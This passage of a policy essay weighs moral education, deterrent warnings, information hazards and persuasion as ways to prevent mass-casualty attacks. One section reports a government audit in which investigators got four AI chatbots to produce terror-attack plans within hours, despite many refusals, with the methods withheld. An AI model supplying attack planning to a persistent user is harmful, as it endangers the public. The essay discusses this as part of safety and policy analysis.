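Persson and Savulescu's most extreme example, the God Machine, would not need to change anyone's values. It is an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the ones to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restriction. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything that stops people from choosing to be good can count as moral enhancement. It may not, but the machine would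 protect the intended victims either way. The machine is a form of control, and its appeal is that it would work even on someone whom no teaching had changed.

### Delay, freedom and balance

In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022), Karolina Kudlek describes the debate as extremely polarized, with no consensus on any relevant aspect. But several of the objections are quite precise.

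In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Elizabeth Fenton argues that if science has to slow down until people are morally better, it may never produce the treatments that would make them so. She also argues that the 2008 paper undervalued what science offers. That paper compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and that people who suffer from disease, disability or crop failure could gain a great deal.

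Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered Fenton directly in *The turn for ultimate harm*. *The current debate* judges their answer largely successful but says it left out her point that moral treatments will themselves require faster science. In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu say that science should continue, with some of it directed at moral improvement. This position is consistent, but it means that dangerous tools may arrive long before the treatments do. They admit that discovering and applying the treatments will take "quite possibly too much time". Fenton's objection does not apply to ordinary moral education, which needs no scientific breakthrough. But moral education is also slow, because children who start school this year will not be adults for more than a decade.

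Harris's main objection is that if a drug makes it impossible to do wrong, doing right is no longer a free choice and deserves no credit. He borrows a line from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that treated people would be free on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, a treated person would be as free as someone who is naturally good. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment could fully determine them either. The second half of this reply weakens their own project, because a treatment that leaves people free to do wrong cannot guarantee that none of them will commit mass murder.

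Harris considers ordinary upbringing and schooling the best methods of moral education available. Using racism as his example, he argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which teachers can correct. He says education, public disapproval and legislation have reduced racism dramatically in a hundred years, and that only a minority are now virulently racist. Persson and Savulescu are less confident and point to the mass killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Even if Harris is right about racism, methods that reduce discrimination but leave a virulent minority may still fail to prevent mass murder.

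The freedom objection also applies to schooling in one respect. Critics often say that education appeals to reason, whereas a drug bypasses it. Persson and Savulescu answer that small children learn language and arithmetic without consenting or weighing arguments. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to shape people without their consent would have to condemn a good deal of ordinary parenting, though it doesn't follow that a state may drug adults.

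The philosopher Nicholas Agar, responding to the 2012 book in his commentary *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), worries that a treatment would strengthen some of the capacities that go into moral judgement and leave others as they were. For example, *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that more empathy may make people kinder to their own group but harsher in retaliation against outsiders. Someone who feels his own people's suffering more intensely might become more willing to kill their enemies. Moral education can go wrong in the same way. A school or a political movement that teaches loyalty and anger at injustice, but little concern for strangers, could well produce more attackers.

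### People who do not want to improve

The philosopher Vojin Rakić accepts moral bioenhancement only if it is voluntary. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, he thinks compulsion would take away people's freedom to act morally by intention, which he considers an essential part of human existence. His position is attractive for most purposes, but voluntary enhancement would not reach the most dangerous people. BioEdge quotes a defender of compulsory treatment who says that volunteers "are not those about whom we should be most worried". Robert Sparrow (2014), a critic of moral bioenhancement, makes the same point in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*. People who distrust the government or are hostile to the majority culture are among the least likely to volunteer, so a programme against terrorism would have to cover everybody. He imagines drugs in the drinking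 water, or aircraft spraying cities with oxytocin, a hormone that some researchers have linked to trust.

Sparrow notes that people vary naturally in how they respond to a drug, so even if everyone had to take one intended to make them more moral, some might remain entirely unchanged while the rest improved. Compulsory schooling has the same limit. Most countries already require it, and every violent extremist who grew up in one of them has presumably had years of lessons about right and wrong.

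A narrower proposal is to treat only the people who seem most dangerous. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* reports that some writers would force treatment on psychopaths, whose antisocial behaviour many studies trace to abnormal empathy or emotional control. But someone would first have to identify who needs it. Also, many attackers are not psychopaths, and some kill out of devotion to a group.

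Andersson also objects that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu think, flawed people will design the policy and supervise the treatment. One of his readers replied that parents and teachers are flawed too, so the objection counts equally against moral education. Andersson agreed, but thought education less risky, partly because a person can always stop listening to a lecture. That protects people from bad teachers, but it also lets a would-be attacker ignore good ones.

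### What ethics classes do to behaviour

For a long time, the evidence on whether teaching ethics changes what people do was discouraging. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against actual behaviour. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues but did not behave clearly better on any of them. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy.

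A controlled study of students was more encouraging. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read one article, could watch a video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. Opinions moved further, with 43 per cent of the first group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second.

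*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, found a similar drop, from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases. It was weaker in one respect, because it compared the students with others who had not taken the classes instead of assigning people to groups. But it now looks fairly solid that an hour or so of ordinary teaching can change what some people do, at least for a while, even when they have to give up something they like.

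The large body of evidence closest to moral education in childhood concerns school programmes that teach children to manage their emotions, consider other people's feelings and settle conflicts. *The Impact of Enhancing Students' Social and Emotional Learning* (Joseph Durlak and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of 213 such programmes with 270,034 pupils. On average, the programmes reduced conduct problems by 0.22 standard deviations, so the typical participant had fewer conduct problems than about 59 per cent of non-participants. In the minority of studies that checked again at least six months later, the reduction was 0.14 standard deviations.

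These effects are small for an average child, but a small shift across a whole population can greatly reduce the number of people at the extreme. Suppose that the inclination to mass violence follows a bell curve, and that only the most extreme one person in a million would act on it. If teaching moved everybody 0.22 standard deviations away from violence, the number of would-be attackers would fall by two thirds, to about one person in three million. Even the faded effect of 0.14 would halve the original number. This may be the most hopeful calculation for moral education, but it assumes that the most dangerous people shift as much as everyone else, which no study of schoolchildren or undergraduates can test. If they don't shift at all, the programme prevents none of their attacks.

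The meat studies have the same limitation. Many of the students had probably never thought hard about eating meat, and they could act on the argument by ordering a meatless lunch. As far as anyone knows, none of them had organized their lives around opposing the argument. A person intent on killing may have organized his life around opposing the moral case against it, and may have friends or a leader who supply him with answers to that case.

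### Teaching scientists about misuse

Biologists are a more promising audience, because there are fewer of them and universities already teach them. In the mid-2000s Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando held seminars with working life scientists, first in Britain and then in other countries. They found that few participants had thought much about whether others might use their research as a weapon, and many knew little about the treaty that bans biological weapons. Teaching can plausibly fix this ignorance, at least among researchers who are merely careless.

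It is much harder to find out whether such teaching prevents deliberate misuse. Evaluations usually measure what participants know or say after a course, and deliberate misuse is too rare to serve as a test. Suppose one biologist in a million would attempt an attack and a course halved that rate. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 47 million biologists in each group, far more than exist. So although no trial has shown that the courses prevent misuse, that doesn't show that they fail. A course on how research could be misused may also teach something useful to the few participants who have bad intentions. Teachers can limit this risk by discussing responsibilities and past cases without going into methods.

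### The people an attacker depends on

Moral education is more likely to influence the people around an attacker than the attacker himself. A plot may need a colleague who answers technical questions, a supplier who fills an unusual order, or a friend who lends a garage. Most of these people do not want to kill anyone. If their upbringing and training have taught them to take the danger seriously, they may refuse, ask an awkward question or tell someone.

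Suppose a plot needs help from five people, each with an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five help is 33 per cent. If moral education lowers each person's chance of agreeing to 60 per cent, the chance that all five help falls to 8 per cent. Teaching that persuades only some people can therefore prevent most of the plots that would otherwise succeed, because a single refusal may be enough. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the attacker cannot replace a helper who refuses. The benefit also shrinks if AI takes over some of the helpers' work. If the plot needs only two people, the same teaching lowers the chance that both help from 64 to 36 per cent.

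The taboo against biological weapons is the best example of a norm that might work in this way. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. Most biologists now regard such work as shameful, so anyone trying to recruit a trained colleague would run a serious risk just by asking. The taboo may also keep some biologists from ever considering an attack. It is difficult to say how much of the restraint is moral, since biological weapons are also hard to control and have often seemed of little military use.

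The taboo failed badly in the Soviet Union. The country helped sponsor the 1972 convention, but within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that concealed a biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Many of the programme's staff were trained scientists or doctors. Ken Alibek, a physician who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same, so he could regard the work as defending his country even though he had been trained to save lives.

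Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. His defection suggests that one person's conscience can expose a plot, but the programme had by then been running for some fifteen years, and nearly everyone else in it had kept quiet. The state paid them, bound them to secrecy by law and told them the work was necessary. An individual attacker can do none of this for the people he recruits, so the taboo against such weapons should be harder for him to overcome than it was for the Soviet state, provided he still needs recruits.

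## What public warnings and threats of punishment do

Threats of punishment have one advantage over moral education, which is that they can work without making anyone a better person. A would-be offender only has to decide that the risk outweighs the gain. Public warnings reach a much wider audience, most of whom never meant any harm, but attackers may learn from them what is worth trying.

### Why the chance of capture matters more than the sentence

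A deterrent message, such as a notice that the police watch a website, works only if the person sees it, believes it, expects the police to catch him, and cares about the consequences. If 70 per cent of people met the first condition, and 70 per cent of those remaining met each later one, only 24 per cent would meet all four.

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and found that the certainty of capture deters far more than the severity of the punishment. He also found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters anyone. These findings conflict with the standard economic model, which Gary Becker set out in 1968. In that model, an offender compares what he hopes to gain with the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, so doubling the sentence should deter about as well as doubling the chance of capture.

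One plausible reason is that people care less about years further in the future. Suppose someone gives each further year in prison 20 per cent less weight than the year before. Doubling a sentence from ten years to twenty then makes it feel only 11 per cent worse, whereas doubling the chance of capture still doubles the expected punishment. Many offenders also don't know what the sentence is, so they may never learn that it has changed.

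The penalties for mass murder are already about as heavy as the law allows, so governments can do little to increase them. But governments can still change how likely a would-be attacker thinks he is to be noticed.

Even a higher chance of arrest may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, because no court can punish him afterwards. For someone who wants to be known, capture can be part of the reward. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had written beforehand that an attacker's arrest would begin the "propaganda phase", so a higher chance of arrest would hardly have deterred him.

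A person who is ready to die still wants his plan to succeed, so if he believes the police would catch him *before* the attack, he has a reason to give up or choose a different plan. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. It is probably the only kind of threat that can influence the most determined people, and it depends on controls that really would stop them.

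### An advert for people shopping for an attack

The best-known field evidence from computer crime concerns "booters", websites that knock a chosen victim offline for a fee, typically $10 to $20 for a month of attacks. The booter floods the victim's connection with more traffic than it can handle, which is called a denial-of-service attack. Many customers are gamers who want to kick a rival out of a match, according to The Record.

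From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when someone in the country searched for a booter, a service that carries out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. In the adverts, which Professional Security reports were aimed at young men, the agency warned that such attacks are illegal. Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the effect in *Booting the Booters* (2019), using five years of records from decoy computers that booters had unwittingly used to relay their traffic. While the adverts ran, attacks on British victims stopped growing, while attacks in the United States kept rising.

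That is an impressive result for a few adverts, but the NCA did not assign people at random to see them, and other events in those months may have contributed. A British court sentenced a teenager over another booter on 19 December 2017, just before the campaign began. In April 2018 police in several countries shut down a large booter called Webstresser, and Europol then reported that 250 of its British users would receive visits or warnings. The records count attacks, not attackers, so we cannot tell from them who gave up. The adverts could reach only people who were searching for a booter. Regular customers already had one they preferred and did not need to search, and they may well have been behind most of the attacks that continued.

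The same study roughly tests Nagin's finding. Highly publicised court cases, including one in which a 19-year-old received two years in custody, had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. A customer learns little about his own chance of arrest from news of a stranger's sentence, but an advert that appears in response to his own search suggests that somebody has noticed him.

Action against booters also reduced attacks. After the owner of HackForums, a big underground forum, closed its booter market in October 2016, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, with three arrests and 15 seized web addresses, cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. These measures did not depend on changing customers' minds, but some customers went elsewhere. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed. Criminologists call it displacement when a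 blocked offender switches to another supplier, method or target.

The NCA later made its threat harder to dismiss by setting up fake booters, because anyone who heard about them could suspect that any booter was run by the police. People who registered on the fake sites got no attack tools, and investigators collected their details so that the agency or the police could contact the British users.

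### Warnings shown at the moment of the offence

David Maimon and colleagues (2014) tested how a legal warning affects people who have already broken into a computer. They set up computers at an American university for intruders to attack, and had some of them display the warning once an intruder was inside. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. Intruders who saw the warning did not leave at once, and they came back as often as those who did not see it, but their visits were shorter. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that the offender limits his risk without giving up the offence. The warning shortened repeat visits less on computers with a faster connection, which are more useful to an intruder.

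Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested warnings on men in Australia who were looking for sexual images. They built a working bodybuilding website with fake adverts for pornography. When a man clicked on one, they randomly either sent him straight to the pornography site's entrance page or showed him a full-screen warning first. The men did not know they were in an experiment. Because the entrance page led nowhere, the researchers could count how many men tried to enter and still avoid showing anyone illegal material.

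The first trial used "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in for images of child abuse. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that 73 per cent of the 100 men who saw no warning tried to enter the site. Of the 99 warned that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48 per cent tried. In the second trial, the fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The figures were 60 per cent without a warning and 43 per cent with one. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) reports 38 per cent when the warning came with a short animation of a man being arrested.

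These are randomized trials of real behaviour, so they are stronger evidence than the evidence from the adverts. But the groups were small, so the true difference in the first trial could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percentage points. The researchers also could not see whether the men who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere.

A larger programme ran on Pornhub's British site in 2022 and 2023. People who searched for terms linked to child abuse saw a warning and a simple chatbot that pointed them to confidential help. Joel Scanlan and colleagues found that in about four fifths of the sessions with a warning, the person did not appear to search for such material again. Their evaluation had no comparison group, so some of these people might have stopped anyway.

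In Prichard's first trial, a single sentence of text turned back roughly a third of the men who would otherwise have gone in, which is a large effect for so small a measure. If it worked equally well on people planning a mass attack, it would reduce ten expected attempts to about 6.6, and the chance of at least one attempt would still be above 99 per cent. It would almost certainly work less well, because most of the men in the trial had clicked on an advert out of curiosity and lost nothing by giving up. The 48 per cent who read about arrest and went in anyway are a better guide to how determined people would behave, though they too had only pressed a button.

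### Warning named people face to face

In focused deterrence, the police already know who the likely offenders are. Boston developed the best-known version in the 1990s to reduce shootings between gangs. Police, social workers and community leaders called gang members to meetings and told them that after the next killing, the whole gang would face every available legal penalty. They also offered help with jobs and schooling. Youth homicides in the city fell by 63 per cent, according to an evaluation by Anthony Braga and colleagues, although homicides were falling in many American cities at the time.

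Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan later reviewed 24 evaluations of such programmes. Crime fell moderately on average, and most in programmes aimed at gangs. None of the studies assigned places or people at random, and the more careful ones found smaller effects. Focused deterrence probably reduces violence, but by less than the Boston figure suggests, and some gang members in every city kept shooting.

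The method addresses the weakest points of an ordinary deterrent message. Gang members can't miss it, and they have good reason to believe an officer who knows their names. They also put pressure on each other, because a shooting by one member gets all his friends into trouble. A loner who tells nobody about his plan has no gang to restrain him, and the police can't invite him to a meeting. Another difference is that most of Boston's gang members wanted to stay alive and out of prison.

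British police have tried something similar with booter customers. In 2015, after someone leaked the user list of a booter called LizardStresser, officers arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had merely registered. Registering was not a crime, but the officers told them that denial-of-service attacks were. The police could do this only because of the leak. A company that runs an AI service has its own list of accounts and knows what each user has asked for, so it could give personal warnings routinely.

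### Nobody has run the trial on AI users

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on people who ask an AI system for help with an attack. Companies refuse requests and close accounts every day, but that does not show how many people give up. OpenAI's ban notice did not stop the person who later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, but one case cannot show how many other people such notices have deterred.

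The covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, are no substitute, because its investigators' job was to keep going after refusals. But the tests suggest how little risk a persistent user may feel. Representatives of one company told the GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts were refused, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Someone who gets a hundred refusals and no visible consequence could reasonably conclude that nobody is watching. In Nagin's terms, the refusals would then have lowered that person's perceived certainty of being caught.

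An AI company could run Prichard's experiment fairly easily. When a request trips a filter, half of the users would get a plain refusal and the other half a refusal with a notice that staff will review the conversation. The company could then count how many in each group reword the request or open a second account. It would miss the people who move to an open-weight model on their own computer, who matter most here. The warning might therefore look successful in the company's figures even if it frightened off a hundred curious teenagers but sent one poisoner to a model that nobody monitors.

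### What al-Qaeda learned from American warnings

A warning can do harm as well as fail. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *attention hazard* as the risk created by drawing attention to a particularly potent idea, even one that is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that suits him, and experts shorten that search when they discuss at length which attack they fear most.

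The standard example is a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, dated 15 April 1999. Zawahiri admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that such weapons were easy to make from common materials. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce the passage in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. It comes from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they had been stolen from Atif's office.

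Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up later in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said instead that Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway aroused al-Qaeda's interest. Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. All of these could have contributed. The memo is good evidence that Zawahiri believed the warnings had influenced the group, but not that the group would have ignored biological weapons without them.

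Cohen's claim, which seems to have attracted Zawahiri, was also greatly exaggerated. Even military programmes had found it difficult to produce and spread anthrax on a large scale. Al-Qaeda started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The scientist's replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the American invasion in 2001 forced him to abandon his laboratory. When he tried to restart the work in Indonesia, a microbiologist he approached refused to cooperate, which fits the argument about helpers in moral education.

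The American warnings therefore arguably did al-Qaeda more harm than good, by drawing it into a project it couldn't complete. It would be dangerous to count on the same result now. In the same message Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, and al-Qaeda spent much of the next two years looking for one. If an AI model could do much of the specialist's job, a group that a warning had made interested might get much further.

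The risk of a public warning depends on what it contains. A minister who needs to fund vaccines has to know that an attack is possible and roughly how bad it could be, but he doesn't need to hear on television that it would be easy. The idea that AI could be misused has been public for years, so another speech about it probably adds little risk, although Bostrom cautions against assuming that repeating a known idea is harmless. Saying which model lacks which safeguard is much more useful to an attacker.

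### Szilard's secret and the auditors' report

Silence also causes problems. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, Leo Szilard cannot warn his colleagues without spreading his secret. Government officials could not explain a ban on nuclear physics without revealing the secret either, so the ban would face strong legal and political challenges. An opponent might publish the secret just to show that the ban was useless, and some people who worked it out would tell their friends to impress them.

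The real Szilard faced a milder form of the dilemma. Early in 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish their work on chain reactions, but they published it anyway. American physicists later kept their results out of the journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. More generally, Bostrom argues in *Information Hazards* that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

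In 2026, the GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the results of its chatbot tests at all, according to Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of information technology and was quoted in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). He thought that keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand". The agency finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. It named the chatbots but withheld the prompts, the methods for getting round the safeguards and the attack instructions, and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

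The GAO could make this compromise because only four companies needed the details. OpenAI could test a newer model with the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, while the public learned only that the safeguards had failed. Szilard had no such option in the "easy nukes" scenario, because any inventive physics student might be the source of a leak and nobody could change the laws of physics to remove the danger. The more a danger depends on a product that someone controls, the easier it is to warn the people who can fix it without telling everybody else.

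The published part carries some risk. A would-be attacker can learn from it that persistence works, since the investigators got usable information from every chatbot in less than 12 hours. It may also repeat Cohen's mistake by leading readers to think that AI had made an attack much easier, which the tests did not measure. Anthropic objected that the auditors had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so they could not say how much extra help the chatbots gave. The GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. On balance the auditors were probably right to publish. Other research had already explored how terrorists could use AI, as FedScoop notes, so attackers probably learned little from the report, and lawmakers got the results of a test that the developers had not known about. But a comparison with a search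 engine would have made the warning more accurate and possibly less tempting.

### Warnings that work through other people

The best argument for public warnings is that even when they don't persuade an attacker, they can stop him by reaching someone who can identify him. In September 1995 the *Washington Post*, sharing the cost with the *New York Times*, printed the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a bomber who had not yet been identified. He had promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. The FBI and the attorney general recommended publication, partly because they hoped a reader would recognize the author. Publication gave Kaczynski the audience he wanted and didn't change his mind, but his brother David, whose wife already suspected Kaczynski, recognized the ideas and phrases. David went to the FBI through a lawyer, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

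Institutions are a less reliable audience, because a warning can persuade a government that something is powerful without persuading it to be careful. Szilard's most successful warning was the letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, and the government eventually responded by building the atomic bomb. Szilard later urged the government to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area first, but he failed to persuade it.

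Cohen's warnings about bioterrorism reached Zawahiri in Afghanistan, but apparently not the office in his own department that sold surplus equipment. The GAO reported in 2003 that the Pentagon had been selling surplus laboratory equipment suitable for growing dangerous microbes, including 199 incubators and 521 centrifuges, at about a tenth of the original price. Some buyers then resold it abroad. The sales that the GAO examined began in October 1999, when Cohen was still defence secretary and still giving those warnings.

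The warnings about AI in 2026 have a mixed record so far. The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab too soon after Ken McCallum's speech about bioweapons for the speech to have been the main cause. More likely, officials had heard the same concerns in private long before, and the speech helped to explain the spending to the public.

In the United States, the companies were the quickest to respond to the GAO's findings, and all four said they had strengthened their products since the tests. OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused more of the original requests and offered safer alternatives more often, but OpenAI did that comparison itself and the GAO had not verified it. The GAO made no recommendations because the report concerned private products rather than a government agency.

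Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, responded to their release by calling for legislation. She wants companies to strengthen safeguards before they release a model and to report illegal activity to the police. Her party won control of the Senate, so she is due to chair the homeland security committee, and MeriTalk reports that one of its first hearings in the new Congress will examine AI risks. The test report gave her evidence for something she already wanted to do, and perhaps a warning usually achieves no more than that with politicians. At the start of December 2026, the hearing was still a plan for early 2027, and leading AI companies were bound at federal level only by promises such as September's voluntary White House accord.

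Hassan said it was "a question of when – not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. American experts had used almost the same phrase about bioterrorism in the late 1990s. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked in the government's own biodefence programme, whereas most of the warnings had featured foreign terrorists. Congress had heard the warnings for years, but most of the billions of dollars it spent on biodefence came only after the deaths.

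## Whether a person set on harm can be talked out of it

A conversation can address a person's own reasons for wanting to do harm, whereas a warning gives everyone roughly the same message. How well the conversation works depends on those reasons, whether the person is still undecided, and whether anyone gets the chance to speak to them.

### Motives, and what might answer them

In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 "active shooters", people who had tried to kill others in a populated place in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The researchers could identify a grievance in 79 per cent of the cases, most often over something that a particular person or an employer had done. Very few of the grievances were ideological. Nearly half of the attackers had been suicidal at some point before the attack. People who use AI for fraud or extortion, by contrast, mostly want money.

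| Motive | What might change the person's mind | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Evidence that the cause rests on false claims, or that violence will damage it | Fellow believers supply answers |
| Grievance | A hearing, an apology or a practical remedy | Some wrongs are past repair |
| Fame | Good reason to expect obscurity or ridicule | Some earlier attackers did become famous |
| Delusion | Medical treatment, since argument rarely helps | The person may not think he is ill |
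| Profit | A safer way to earn, or a real risk of loss | The crime may pay well |
| Wish to die | Help with the despair, and time | He may see no future worth protecting |

The motives usually overlap more than the table suggests, as they did in three attacks in the United States in 2025. According to investigators, all three attackers had consulted an AI chatbot beforehand.

Matthew Livelsberger, a serving soldier, killed himself on 1 January in an attack outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas that left seven other people with minor injuries. In notes on his phone he called it a wake-up call for the country, but he also wrote that he needed to clear his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. On 17 April a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner, and said they had found no connection between him and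 the victims. Records of his chatbot conversations reportedly include questions about loneliness and about how much news coverage an attack there would get. On 17 May Guy Bartkus died attacking a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four other people. He believed it is wrong to bring anyone into existence without their consent and wanted human life to end.

Bartkus is the closest of the three to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, though he attacked one clinic rather than civilization. Philosophers have published serious replies to his view, but he had reportedly lost a close friend a few weeks earlier, and someone who noticed his grief might have had a better chance of dissuading him than someone who refuted his philosophy. Similarly, a good argument about American politics would not have eased Livelsberger's guilt.

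### How many hesitate

On 20 August 2013 an armed man walked into a primary school near Atlanta and told the bookkeeper, Antoinette Tuff, that he had nothing to live for. She told him about the end of her marriage and her suicide attempt, and said that she loved him. She hardly argued with him, but she persuaded him that he could still stop, and he surrendered. He had fired at the police, but nobody was hurt.

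Research suggests that his indecision was not unusual. Jillian Peterson, James Densley and colleagues studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that nearly half had told someone about their plans. Those who had were more likely to have been suicidal or to have had counselling, so the researchers suggested that telling someone may be a cry for help. It can also be a boast or a threat. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari interviewed imprisoned Palestinians who had set out on suicide attacks but not completed them, and many said they had hesitated after agreeing to go.

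Pete Simi and Steven Windisch asked former American white supremacists why people in such a violent movement had not tried to kill large numbers. Some thought a massacre would damage the cause, and some preferred fighting people face to face. Others became busy with something else or fell out with their comrades. Some had moral qualms. A persuader could easily strengthen only the moral qualms and the belief that a massacre would backfire, but the other reasons suggest that delaying someone may help, because lives and friendships change.

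Nobody knows what share of would-be attackers give up, because an abandoned plan usually leaves no record. As a result, the existing studies make talking look less effective than it is. In the FBI's sample, somebody had raised the worrying behaviour directly with the future attacker in 83 per cent of the cases where people had noticed it. But the sample includes only people who went on to attack, so it leaves out anyone who was talked out of it.

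### Exit programmes and the people who join them

Researchers distinguish *deradicalization*, a change in what someone believes, from *disengagement*, which means only that the person stops taking part in violence. Someone can disengage without changing their beliefs, perhaps because they have married or are tired of prison, and this protects potential victims for as long as it lasts.

Many programmes aim at both. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, describes a common approach in which staff organize services tailored to each person at risk, which might include counselling, help with finding work, or talks with a religious mentor.

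Some reported results are excellent. EXIT-Germany, which helps people leave the far right, has said that only about 3 per cent of the several hundred people it worked with went back. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the programme, partly because reoffending may be rare anyway. Thomas Renard examined several hundred people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium and found that fewer than 5 per cent returned to terrorism. They came from a different movement, but the comparison shows that a low relapse rate alone is weak evidence that a programme works.

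The larger problem is selection bias. People contact an exit programme because they are already thinking of leaving. Suppose there are 100 extremists and half of them have doubts. Without any help, 60 per cent of the doubters and 10 per cent of the others would leave within a few years. Now suppose a useless programme attracts 40 of the doubters and five of the others. About 54 per cent of its participants would leave, compared with 19 per cent of the people who didn't join. The programme would appear to have nearly tripled the rate of leaving, even though it changed nobody's mind.

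Compulsory programmes avoid some of this bias, but they give people a reason to pretend they have changed. Usman Khan had taken part in two British programmes for terrorist offenders, one in prison and one after his release. In November 2019 he murdered two people at an event in London about educating prisoners. His case shows how hard it is for staff to judge whether an offender has changed when the offender's freedom depends on their opinion, though one failure can't show that the programmes are useless.

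In one of the better field studies, David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues surveyed about 600 former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, who were in detention after its defeat. Over a year, support for violent struggle fell among those who received the full rehabilitation programme, which included education, job training and counselling. It did not fall significantly among those who received a minimal version. However, the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. The Tigers had also just lost their war, so their members had unusually good reasons to reconsider.

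Evidence of this quality is scarce. Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies (2022) reported that the reviews that had combined programmes' effects covered only laboratory studies with fairly small samples. So exit programmes may well help people who already want to leave, but there is very little evidence that they persuade anyone else to.

### Ćirković's plan to shrink the residual

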